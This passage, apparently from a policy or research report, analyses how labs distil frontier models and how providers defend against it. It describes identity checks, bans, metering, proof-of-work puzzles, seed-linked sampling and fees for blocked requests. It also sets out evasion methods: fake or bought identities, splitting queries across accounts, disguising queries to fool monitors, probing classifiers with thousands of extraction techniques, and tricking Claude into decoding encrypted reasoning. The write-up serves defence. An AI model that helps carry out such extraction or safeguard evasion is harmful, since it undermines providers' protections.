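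Some laboratories obtained realistic requests from their own users. Xiaomi saved customers' conversations with its MiMo models, then sent them to Claude to produce training data. Most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began just as a free trial of one model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to attract those conversations. These requests come from people doing real work, so a provider can't easily identify them by their content.

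### Identity checks and fast bans

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. Signs of resale, or of use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, can trigger a request, and the company bans accounts that don't comply. This burdens honest customers less than universal checks would, but Anthropic never checks accounts that raise no suspicion.

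Such checks raise the price of an account without making it prohibitive. Qian reports that sellers use forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. As a rough guide to the price, she cites Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises. Black-market dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. At $30 each, the roughly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool would have cost $150,000. That is less than half a percent of the whole campaign's cost at list price, if its exchanges were long pieces of reasoning.

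How long an account survives matters as much as its price. According to *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that it often bans distillation accounts less than two hours after they join a campaign. The table divides the price of an account by the number of exchanges it makes before a ban, assuming 860 a day, the average at Alibaba's peak.

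| Price of an account | Banned after 2 hours (72 exchanges) | After 1 day (860) | After 30 days (25,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (phone check) | 0.4 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.001 cents |
| $30 (identity check) | 42 cents | 3.5 cents | 0.1 cents |
| $70 (ready-made cloud account) | 97 cents | 8.1 cents | 0.3 cents |

These amounts are added to the price of the exchange itself, which is 26 cents for a long piece of reasoning on Opus 4.7. If accounts cost $30 and were banned within two hours, the total would be 68 cents. That would be enough to deter Alibaba's campaign if its break-even price were 30 cents, the lowest estimate, but not if it were $2.98, the higher estimate. Requiring an identity check but banning accounts slowly would add almost nothing to the total, as would quickly banning accounts that cost 26 cents.

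The cost per exchange depends heavily on how many accounts detection misses. If every $70 account lasted two hours, each exchange would cost 97 cents. If 5 percent lasted a month instead, the average account would deliver about 1,360 exchanges, at about 5 cents each. The share of accounts a provider misses is therefore more important to report than how quickly it bans the ones it catches.

### Linking accounts to one operator

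Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one at a time. If a provider can do that, it can apply a single limit to the whole group. In Anthropic's Start tier, 3,500 separate accounts could together spend $1.75 million a month, but only $500 if they were limited as one customer.

A provider can link accounts most easily through shared payment cards and internet addresses. Without those, it has to rely on the content and timing of the accounts' queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested detection by content, using simulated campaigns inserted into real chat logs. Each campaign had 50 accounts, and each account sent no more queries than a typical user. Monitors that checked each account separately caught a campaign built on generated mathematics problems in at most 1 percent of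 weeks. A test that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar query topics caught the same campaign in 93 percent of weeks.

Nearly all the accounts that test flagged (94 to 100 percent) belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. Timing may help find the others. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before it sends the next request. At most eight accounts can be busy at any moment, and when one goes quiet another soon becomes active, a pattern that 40 independent users wouldn't produce.

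Khilar used such patterns to rank accounts by how likely they were to belong to a campaign, starting from a fifth of the campaign's accounts and ranking the rest. Twenty minutes of traffic was enough for several types of campaign software. A randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92 to 100 percent of the time, including in tests among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service.

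These results are promising, but the test conditions were favorable. In the content tests, simulated campaigns made up 14 to 50 percent of the observed accounts. Khilar found no dependable detector when the share was 2.5 percent or less, and a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 percent. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys also produces the same timing pattern as a campaign, so a provider would need other evidence before banning anyone. It could reasonably apply a joint limit while it investigated.

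Relayed traffic is the hardest to detect. When a laboratory forwards its own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did, the queries may be statistically identical to those of other users. If they are, a monitor that looks only at queries can't tell them apart. Both companies also saved relayed exchanges for training, so a provider can't treat this traffic as only resale.

### Sharing evidence and pursuing resellers

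Because the same networks serve several laboratories and sell several providers' models, evidence from one company can help another. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as the internet addresses of known operators, with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing also makes it harder for a copier to move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because Zhipu's staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

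Legal penalties could raise L, the attacker's expected loss. Uren doubts that American action against the resale market would achieve much, since the market is profitable and most of its customers have nothing to do with distillation. Penalties aimed at particular companies seem more promising to him. Alibaba, for example, has a New York share listing and American business to lose. But when American officials prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, the government held back to avoid worsening relations with China.

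Feldman is more optimistic and argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. China also has grounds to act, because its rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian says most transfer stations ignore these rules and go unpunished, although the risk grows with the size of the business. Wallstreetcn reports that the authorities have detained at least one operator.

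Governments can also restrict the supply of phone numbers, which would raise the cost of accounts on every service that verifies them. In April 2025, the United Kingdom outlawed SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that receive verification messages in bulk. Russia later banned registering accounts for other people. The University of Cambridge found that sellers had suspended Russian verifications by September 2025, but sellers operating from Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

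## Metering what each user learns instead of counting queries

Information metering limits or charges users by how much their queries reveal about the model. A cap on requests treats a customer who learns one answer by asking the same question a thousand times the same as an attacker who may learn enough to copy the model from a thousand well-chosen questions. Researchers have built information meters for classifiers and image models, and these meters work well against attackers whose queries look unlike a customer's. There is still no established way to measure how much users learn from a language model's long answers.

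### Training a stand-in copy for each user

The most direct way to find out what a user could have learned is to train a copy of the model on that user's queries. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, did this for decision trees on BigML, a machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS) platform. Their monitor trains a decision tree on each user's queries and the replies, then compares it with the owner's tree.

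The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is. If a share pᵢ of the set S has label i, then

**Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ**

Entropy is 0 when every item has the same label and 1 when two labels are equally common. The owner supplies a validation set of examples with known labels. A tree sorts these examples into its leaves, and the tree's information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the leaves, weighted by leaf size. A user's extraction status is the gain of the user's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree.

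Suppose the validation set describes 100 borrowers, 50 of whom repaid, so its entropy is 1. The owner's tree separates the two groups perfectly, so its gain is 1. A user's tree sorts the borrowers into two leaves of 50, each with 45 of one kind and 5 of the other. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 and the extraction status is 53 percent. A user who sent the same query a thousand times would have a tree with a single leaf, no gain and a status of zero.

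The owner sets a threshold and gets a warning when any user passes it. Kesarwani and colleagues also suggest that a user's status could determine the price of further queries.

Retraining a tree for every user takes a lot of computing, so they also designed a meter that needs less, based on coverage. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each input that the user has tried. Those ranges form a box, and the extraction status is the share of each class's region that the user's boxes fill, weighted by how common the class is. This meter works only for numerical inputs.

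Both meters can also be applied to a group of users who may be working together. Checking every group of five among 1,000 users would take more than 8 trillion comparisons. Kesarwani and colleagues start with the best-informed user and repeatedly add whoever most raises the group's extraction status, which takes just under 5,000 comparisons. They tested this with the coverage meter on ten simulated attackers. After 1,000 queries each, the extraction status was 28 percent for one user, 51 percent for three and 69 percent for five.

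All ten users in that test were attackers, so it doesn't measure how often the search would flag honest customers. The search always returns the best-informed group, and five unrelated heavy users might together know most of a model. A high joint status means the group could copy the model if its members pooled their answers, but it is weak evidence that they are pooling them.

### From disagreement to a hashing puzzle

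Dziedzic and colleagues built a meter for image classifiers and attached a cost to it. The provider prepares by dividing its training data into separate parts and training a model on each. They used 250 such models for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 50 for CIFAR-10. The system then handles each batch of queries as follows:

1. Every model in the ensemble votes on the class of each image. The more the models disagree, the higher the query's privacy cost.
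2. The system adds the cost to the user's running total.
3. It compares that total with the total it would expect from a normal user after the same number of queries.
4. It converts the excess, x, into a length of time that grows as aˣ. The experiments set a to 1.0075.
5. It sends the user a puzzle that should take about that long and releases the answers once the user has solved it.

The answers come from the provider's original model, so they are as accurate as before.

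The privacy cost comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a system's outputs reveal about its training data. If nearly all the models agree, the answer hardly depends on any one part of the data, so releasing it reveals little. The calculation supposes that someone adds random noise to the vote counts, and estimates the probability that the noise changes the winner:

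**½·Σ erfc((n₁ − nᵢ) / 2σ)**

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ the number for each other class, and σ the amount of noise. The function erfc falls from 1 toward 0 as the gap in votes widens. With 250 voters and σ = 10, a vote of 245 to 5 gives a probability of practically zero, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24 percent.

The puzzle is a form of proof of work. The provider sends a string of characters, and the user looks for an ending to add to it that makes a hash function return a number starting with k zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the user can only guess and check. Each guess has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success, so the puzzle takes 2ᵏ tries on average, which is 1,024 for k = 10 and about a million for k = 20. The provider can check the solution with a single hash.

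Dziedzic and colleagues adapted an existing system, HashCash, which counts zeros in hexadecimal, so each additional zero multiplies the work by 16. Their version counts zeros in binary, so each additional zero only doubles the work, which gives the provider finer control over the delay.

### The attacker who resembles a customer

The table compares the time needed to query the model with and without the puzzles. The normal user sends images from the victim's domain in random order. The last column is the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

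| Dataset | Queries sent | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 by a normal user | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 10,000 unrelated photographs | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds (5.9 hours) | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 2 million synthetic images | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |
| MNIST | 8,000 images from the domain (MixMatch) | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
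| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 unrelated photographs | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million synthetic images | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 images from the domain (MixMatch) | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles made the attack with unrelated photographs nearly 300 times slower on MNIST while delaying the normal user by only ten seconds. But they barely slowed the attack using MixMatch, a training method that needs few labels because it also learns from unlabeled images. That attack produced the most accurate copy on both datasets. The attacker sends the same kind of images as a normal user and so gets similar puzzles. In another test, 100 such queries were enough for a 98 percent accurate copy on MNIST, and the puzzles added less than a third of a second.

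The meter responds mainly to how unusual the queries are. On MNIST, a normal user's queries had an average privacy cost of 0.26, the same as the MixMatch attacker's, while unrelated photographs averaged 0.53. Yet a copy learned hardly more from 10,000 unrelated photographs than from 10,000 ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, 9,000 unrelated photographs produced a slightly less accurate copy than 9,000 ordinary ones (64.0 percent compared with 65.7) but took 131 times as long to query, so the system delayed the less efficient method more.

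That may still be useful, because the puzzles slow down attackers without images from the victim's domain, who depend most on the victim model. An attacker with plenty of such images could get labels elsewhere, as Shafran and colleagues showed.

The delay is a weaker deterrent when measured in money. Even at $3 per hour of computing, the 5.9 hours for MNIST would cost an attacker about $18, and the 34 days for synthetic CIFAR-10 images about $2,500. An attacker with many machines can also work on many puzzles at once. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that users with faster hardware finish sooner, so a puzzle that inconveniences a customer with an old computer can be trivial for a well-equipped attacker.

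They also tested attackers who know how the meter works. One attacker was able to compute the exact privacy loss for every image and sent only the images with the lowest values. In the SVHN test, this attacker used unrelated photographs against a variant of the meter that takes votes from the most similar training images. Querying took 254 seconds, about the same as for a normal user, compared with almost 69 hours for an attacker who chose photographs at random. The copy was 88.3 percent accurate instead of 92.5. The method worked much less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the attacker still needed about 7 and 39 hours, respectively. Real attackers would have to estimate the privacy loss, but the SVHN result is a good reason to keep the details of a meter secret.

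Metering takes computing power on the provider's side too. Labeling 64 images took 0.21 seconds on MNIST without the privacy calculation and 0.46 seconds with it. On SVHN, the time rose from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. A simpler meter, based on how uncertain the victim model is about each image, added almost no time. However, an attacker can estimate that uncertainty more easily whenever the service returns probabilities.

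### Covering an encoder's output space

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) meters how widely a user's queries range. It protects image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, that describes its content. Customers use representations to train classifiers for particular tasks. A customer who sorts photographs of clothing gets representations that lie close together, whereas someone copying the whole encoder needs examples from across the full range of representations.

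B4B divides the encoder's output space into 4,096 buckets, so that similar representations usually land in the same one, and counts how many each user has filled. Users with ordinary tasks filled less than 30 percent of the buckets after 50,000 queries. An attacker sending pictures from ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, filled about 80 percent after 100,000.

The penalty is random noise in the representations. If c is the share of buckets filled, the noise has a standard deviation of

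**σ = λ·(e^(ln(α/λ)·c/β) − 1)**

The provider chooses α, β and λ. A user who has filled a share β of the buckets should get noise α, and λ keeps the noise low before then. Dubiński and colleagues used α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.000001.

| Buckets filled | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 76% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 |

At a noise level of about 0.5, classifiers trained on the representations did no better than guessing. Honest users receive far less noise, and a customer's CIFAR-10 classifier was 90.2 percent accurate with B4B and 90.4 percent accurate without it.

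Without a defense, an encoder copied with 50,000 queries gave 65.2 percent accuracy on the same task, and one copied with 100,000 queries gave 68.1 percent. When the victim used B4B, accuracy fell from 35.7 percent with 50,000 queries to 12.0 percent with 100,000, so the extra queries made the copy worse. This is a large advantage over a query cap, which limits how much data an attacker has but leaves every answer useful.

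B4B relies on the attacker wanting to copy the whole encoder. Someone who wants to copy only its performance on one task can stay within a small part of the output space and get clean answers, like the MixMatch attacker. A customer building a general image search engine, however, would have a legitimate reason to fill many buckets. The provider can raise β for such customers, but that also lets attackers cover more of the output space.

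### When the attacker splits the queries

A running total resets with each new account. In the MNIST test, 10,000 unrelated photographs had a privacy cost of 5,301, which was 2,725 more than a normal user's total. If the attacker split the photographs evenly among 100 accounts, each account's excess would be only about 27. Since the puzzle time grows exponentially with the excess, the attacker would do far less work in total than with a single account. The attacker would still have to solve puzzles for every account, as Dziedzic and colleagues argue, but the puzzles would be easy.

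They propose another solution but leave it for future work. The provider would price each query by its own privacy cost, without keeping a running total, so splitting the queries would save nothing.

Their published figures suggest this would be a weak deterrent. An unrelated photograph had about twice the privacy cost of an ordinary image on MNIST, but only 18 percent more on CIFAR-10. Most of the delay in the tests came from an excess that built up over thousands of queries, which pricing each query separately would miss. The provider could make the price rise more steeply, but honest users would then pay heavily for ambiguous images, which may be the ones they most need classified. Asking the same question a thousand times would also cost a thousand times as much as asking it once, because the price wouldn't account for repetition.

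B4B makes it hard for an attacker to combine the representations returned to different accounts. It transforms each account's representations in a different secret way, for example by shuffling the numbers in them or adding constants at random positions. This barely affects a customer who always uses the same account. An attacker with two accounts has to send some of the same pictures through both to learn how to convert one set of representations into the other, and the conversion is imperfect.

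| Accounts | Queries in total | CIFAR-10 accuracy with the copied encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 39.6% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 33.9% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 26.6% |

Because Dubiński and colleagues hold the total at 100,000 queries and set aside 10,000 per account for learning the conversion, an attacker with ten accounts would have none left for training. Ten accounts sending 50,000 queries each would leave 400,000 for training, but the experiments don't cover an attacker with that many queries. Using two accounts instead of one more than tripled the copy's accuracy, though it remained well below the 68.1 percent possible without B4B.

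Zhang, Chen and Wagner's *SEAT* (2021) detects suspicious accounts so that the provider can close them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that the detector uses an encoder trained to recognize similar queries, because extraction queries tend to resemble one another in ways that a customer's don't. The attacker has to replace each closed account, so the number of accounts needed for an extraction is a natural measure of the defense. *SEAT* reports that the defense makes extraction cost 3.8 to 16 times as much.

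The value of such an increase depends on the price of an account. If the number of accounts needed rises by the same factor, an attacker who would otherwise need ten would need 38 to 160. These would cost about $10 to $42 at 26 cents each, the price of an American phone verification, or $1,140 to $4,800 at $30 each, a rough price for passing an identity check. The higher cost would have been prohibitive for most of the classical extractions described earlier, but negligible for the largest language model campaigns.

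*FDINet* (2023) describes a detector that can also link accounts. It scores how much the features of a user's images differ from those of the training data. It identified colluding attackers with more than 91 percent accuracy by looking for accounts with similar scores. Like Kesarwani and colleagues' group search, this lets a provider meter several accounts as one. An attacker who uses images from the victim's domain should again be the hardest to catch, since those images differ least from the training data.

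### What a long answer reveals

A classifier replies with one of a few labels, so the provider can calculate the most information a reply could reveal. A choice among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. By the same calculation, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry about 166,000 bits, but much of that is just the choice of wording. A copier cares how much a student model improves after training on the trace, which depends on the student.

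Khilar trained two small student models on answers to mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 points on a school arithmetic test from the first 100 questions and nothing from the next 900. Khilar concludes that it already had the skill and learned only how to format an answer. SmolLM2-360M, which lacked the skill, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 questions, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. A meter calibrated on Qwen2.5-0.5B would stop counting after 100 questions, even though SmolLM2-360M kept improving up to 10,000.

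The ensemble method doesn't transfer well to language models either. Two models can agree on an answer but write it in different words, so the provider would need some other way to count their votes. It would also have to train dozens of versions of a model whose final training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Several recent papers define a quantity that such a meter might use, but each measures something narrower or different:

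- *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) studies classifiers that return a probability for every class. If the model gives nearly identical probabilities for all pictures of cats, they teach a student little beyond the label "cat". The paper measures how far a model is from that state, and it has no obvious equivalent for an essay or a program.
- *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the information that helps a student in the scores a language model assigns to possible next tokens, and removes some of it. In one test a student's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 11.98 percent. This helps only if the provider returns those scores, and the large campaigns of 2026 needed only text.
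- *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) expresses the difficulty of extraction in bits, as security engineers do for passwords. A cost of zero means that the attacker succeeds on the first try. But the paper is about extracting passages that the model memorized from its training data, so a low cost says nothing about how easily someone could copy the model's ability to program.

Until someone finds a better measure, a provider could train a stand-in student on an account's exchanges, as Kesarwani and colleagues did. *DistillGuard* (2026) divides the benchmark score of a student trained under a defense by the score of one trained without the defense. A provider could score its stand-in similarly, by comparing a student trained on a suspicious account's data with one trained on a known extraction dataset.

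A provider could afford to do this for a few suspects. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 1,000 traces took Muennighoff and colleagues about seven processor-hours, which would cost $10 to $21 at the rental prices used earlier. Checking a million accounts would cost $10 million to $21 million each time. The provider would also have to guess which base model the copier has, and a wrong guess could make a serious extraction look harmless.

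Coverage would be easier to track, but B4B's measure of it would often be misleading. Copying an encoder requires a wide range of inputs, whereas someone copying one skill of a language model needs many examples of the same kind. An ordinary chatbot user who asks about recipes, taxes and travel might therefore have higher coverage than a copier who sends only programming problems.

Providers would do better to count the distinct problems each account submits within a skill they want to protect. Suppose a developer's coding agent sends 10,000 requests in a month while working on 50 tasks, and a copier sends 10,000 separate problems. A limit of 1,000 distinct problems would stop the copier without affecting the developer. It would also stop a company testing the model on a large set of problems, and it would miss a copier who wants long agent sessions on a few problems. If a copier already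 knew which questions to ask, the limit would not prevent an extraction like that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who greatly improved a student model with 1,000 well-chosen traces.

### Making disguise expensive

A provider can also compare the topics of incoming queries with those of past traffic. This measures how unusual the queries are, which is only a rough guide to how much the user learns from them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested batches of 1,500 queries, which could come from one account or many. The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of benign batches. It caught 59 percent of batches in which one query in 20 came from an attacker, and nearly 94 percent when the share was one in ten. A version of SEAT adapted to the same task had a false-positive rate of 13.6 percent.

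The 0.3 percent may not hold in practice. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on real chat logs, it raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of weeks and caught a campaign of generated mathematics problems in 60 percent. Real users' topics change from week to week, and those changes can exceed a threshold based on past traffic even when there is no attack.

Even an imperfect monitor can raise the number of queries an attacker needs (n in the deterrence condition) by forcing the attacker to imitate ordinary users. In Khilar's logs, only about 1.5 percent of ordinary queries were useful for learning mathematics. An attacker who copied that mix exactly would have to send about 680,000 queries to include 10,000 useful ones. To measure how much an attacker loses by disguising a campaign, Khilar trained SmolLM2-360M on 3,000 queries from each of several campaigns.

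| Campaign | Gain in arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 10.4 points |
| Half mathematics problems, half ordinary queries | 7.6 points |
| Mathematics problems rewritten to match real users' messages | 4.4 points |
| Real users' queries, half of them mathematical | 2.2 points |

No detector caught the last two campaigns, but they lost 58 and 79 percent of the gain. Khilar cautions that the experiment used one small student model and one test, and that the undetected campaigns' gains come from a few problems out of 400.

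These results differ from the MixMatch result because the customers ask for different things. Customers of a digit classifier send pictures of digits, which are what a copier needs, so the copier can blend in without sending less useful queries. Most users of a general chatbot send questions that teach a copier little about mathematics. Blending in is easy again where honest customers want the skill the copier is after, as on a coding service, where many customers send programming problems all day. A company that relays its own users' requests, as Moonshot did, doesn't need to imitate anyone.

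*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) extends B4B's approach to text by making the answers from different accounts less useful when combined. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The method derives the seed from the question's topic and how many questions the account has already asked on that topic. An account that asks the same question 16 times still gets 16 independent answers, but if 16 new accounts each ask it once, they all get the same answer because their seeds are identical.

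This matters to copiers who want several answers to each question, as Guha and colleagues did. In the simplest version of the method, 100 accounts that each collect 1,000 answers end up with only 1,000 different answers in total. The gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so here it would be about ten times as large as with 100,000 independent answers. Diao and colleagues report that students trained on the linked answers did worse at mathematics and programming, while each individual account received answers of normal quality.

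The method restores some of the effectiveness of per-account caps, because the copier needs more queries from each account and can't make up for a low cap by opening more accounts. It probably protects less when a campaign covers many topics and never repeats a question, since different questions still get different answers. A copier might also recover some variety by having each account ask its questions in a different order, so that the seeds no longer match.

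## Making suspected extraction cost more

A provider that can recognize the requests copiers tend to make can charge for those requests or limit the accounts that send them. It doesn't need to measure how much a user learns, or change prices and caps for other customers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was charging for requests that ask Claude to write out its hidden reasoning and limiting the accounts that sent them.

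### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic runs its newer models with classifiers, separate programs that can stop a model from answering. For a while, copiers could test these classifiers for free. According to the June 2026 version of *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that a classifier stopped before any output, or count it against the customer's rate limits.

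Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24. 许 reports one condition for the charge, that the safeguard must wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Under the November version of *Refusals and fallback*, the charge applies to blocked requests that ask Claude to reproduce its reasoning, could help develop a competing AI model, or could enable biological harm. Requests blocked for suspected cyber misuse are still free, but every blocked request now counts against rate limits.

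Customers pay the model's normal rates for blocked requests. In Anthropic's example, a blocked request has 412 input tokens and no output tokens, so the charge seems to cover only the input. A blocked request with 2,000 input tokens on Opus 5.5 would then cost 0.8 cents, compared with 20.8 cents if Claude answered it with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer also pays for the output up to that point.

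### The price of a usable trace

Suppose each request costs p and a fraction y of the requests produce data the copier can use. Each usable item then costs

**p / y**

If a copier spends as much as before but collects 10 to 100 times fewer items, each item costs 10 to 100 times more. A trace that used to cost 21 cents would cost between $2.10 and $21.

This assumes that a failed request costs as much as a successful one. That is roughly true when Claude answers in full but returns only a summary of its reasoning. It isn't true of a blocked request, which produces no output to pay for. If b is the charge for a failure, the cost of a usable item is

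**p + b·(1 − y) / y**

The table applies this to Opus 5.5. The agent step is the one priced earlier, which reads a long history mostly from the cache.

| Share of requests that yield a full trace | Long reasoning, failures cost the full price | Long reasoning, failures cost the input only | Agent step, failures cost the input only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.21 | $0.21 | $0.07 |
| 50% | $0.42 | $0.22 | $0.12 |
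| 10% | $2.08 | $0.28 | $0.47 |
| 1% | $20.80 | $1.00 | $4.43 |

When blocked requests were free, b was zero and a copier paid 21 cents for a long trace no matter how many attempts failed. Charging for the input of blocked requests raises that to only 28 cents when nine in ten attempts fail, and to $1.00 when 99 in 100 fail. The $1.00 figure is above the lower break-even estimates for MiniMax and Alibaba (68 and 30 cents) but well below the higher ones ($8.39 and $2.98). Charging for input matters more for agent sessions, where input accounts for most of the cost.

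A careful copier can also keep most failures out of the main campaign. Anthropic describes a laboratory that ran a test of more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger attack using the techniques that had worked. At 0.8 cents each, 12,000 blocked requests would cost $96. If the larger attack collected even 10,000 traces before Anthropic stopped it, the test would have added about a cent to the cost of each trace.

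Tighter limits on repeat offenders could do more to hinder such a search. Anthropic's standard limits wouldn't slow it, because an account in the Start tier can send 12,000 requests in three minutes. If Anthropic instead restricted an account to 100 requests a day after its first few suspicious attempts, finishing the test in a day would take about 120 accounts. Those would cost $3,600 at $30 each but only $31 at 26 cents each, so the effect of this penalty also depends on the price of an account.

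A provider can reverse a tighter limit more easily than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify the limit while someone checks whether the account belongs to a copier or to a developer with an unusual prompt.

### What cut the harvest by 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic estimates that its defenses reduced the reasoning data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. According to its post, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The estimate doesn't cover final answers and summaries, which distillers may still be collecting in large numbers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

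The estimate covers Anthropic's measures together, and Anthropic had been charging for blocked requests for only 18 days when it published the figure on October 12.

Another measure closes a loophole that let customers recover Claude's hidden reasoning. The API gives customers an encrypted record of this reasoning, called a thinking block, and their programs send it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these records, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into readable text.

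Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check of the same name, in which the API now verifies that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. On Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

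On several models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. A ban therefore does more damage to a copier's work. Previously, a copier who lost one account could use another to decode the encrypted reasoning collected with the first. Now losing the account makes the stored blocks useless, unless the copier has already extracted the text. 许 adds that older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, so copiers can't decode a new model's blocks on an older model with weaker safeguards.

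The classifiers have blocked direct requests, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

Anthropic could estimate the effect of billing on its own by comparing how often accounts retry after each type of block. Cyber blocks are still free, so if retries have fallen more after reasoning blocks than after cyber blocks since September 24, that would suggest that the charge deters retries. The comparison would be imperfect, since people trying to get help with hacking may react differently from people collecting training data.

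Even a 99 percent reduction in a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1. A 90 percent reduction would leave 15 million. A copier who chooses questions well could still train a strong student model on the remaining data. The measures would be more effective if the campaign needed to cover many skills, or if the remaining exchanges were mostly on topics the copier didn't want.

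### What a full trace is worth

Anthropic tested how much worse a copier's model performs when it is trained on summaries of reasoning traces instead of the full traces. 许 reports that a model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of solving real problems in open-source software, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8 percent. The model trained on summaries failed about 44 percent more problems (28.2 percent of the test instead of 19.6 percent).

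The result depends on the student's score before training, which is not reported. Summaries delivered 58 percent of the gain from full traces if that score was 60 percent, but only 17 percent if it was 70 percent.

Full traces are therefore worth paying extra for, and there are two limits on how much. One is the value of the additional 8.6 points. If a rival values them at G and needs n traces, it would pay a premium of at most

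**G / n**

for each trace. Suppose the points are worth $5 million.

| Traces needed | Highest premium per trace |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 |
| 800,000 | $6.25 |
| 13 million | $0.38 |

A charge per trace is least effective against a copier with a good base model and carefully chosen questions, who needs few traces and can afford a very high price for each. It is much more effective against a campaign that collects millions of exchanges with little selection.

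The other limit is the cost of making up the 8.6 points another way. If ten summarized exchanges taught the student as much as one full trace, the trace would be worth no more than the price of those exchanges, about $2.08 on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether more summaries would close the gap. A freely available teacher that shows all its reasoning might also close part of it.

A copier who faces a price of $20 per full trace may settle for summaries rather than give up. The deterrence condition therefore has to be checked separately for copies made from full traces and copies made from summaries. Charging more for full traces doesn't make copying from summaries more expensive, but a rival who settles for summaries ends up with a worse product, which may be enough for a provider that competes on quality.

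Restrictions on traces probably affect the stage of training where distillation helps most. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert) considers distillation a key step in supervised fine-tuning and in the training that first gives a model the habit of reasoning. He still considers a model like Fable too expensive for grading attempts during reinforcement learning, and doubts that it would help much. If he is right, list prices already discourage using the most expensive models as graders, and restrictions on traces target their more valuable use in fine-tuning and early reasoning training.

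### How large a penalty would have to be

Charging different buyers different prices, which economists call price discrimination, works here only if the provider can tell copiers from customers, at least roughly. Kesarwani and colleagues propose pricing queries by how much a user has extracted, which requires an estimate of what the user has learned. A charge for blocked requests avoids that estimate because it depends only on what the user asks for.

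The necessary penalty is easy to calculate if the detection rate is known. Let g be the gap between a copier's break-even price and the normal price of an exchange, and let β be the share of extraction attempts that the classifier blocks. Each success comes with β / (1 − β) blocked attempts on average, so the penalty f must be at least

**f = g·(1 − β) / β**

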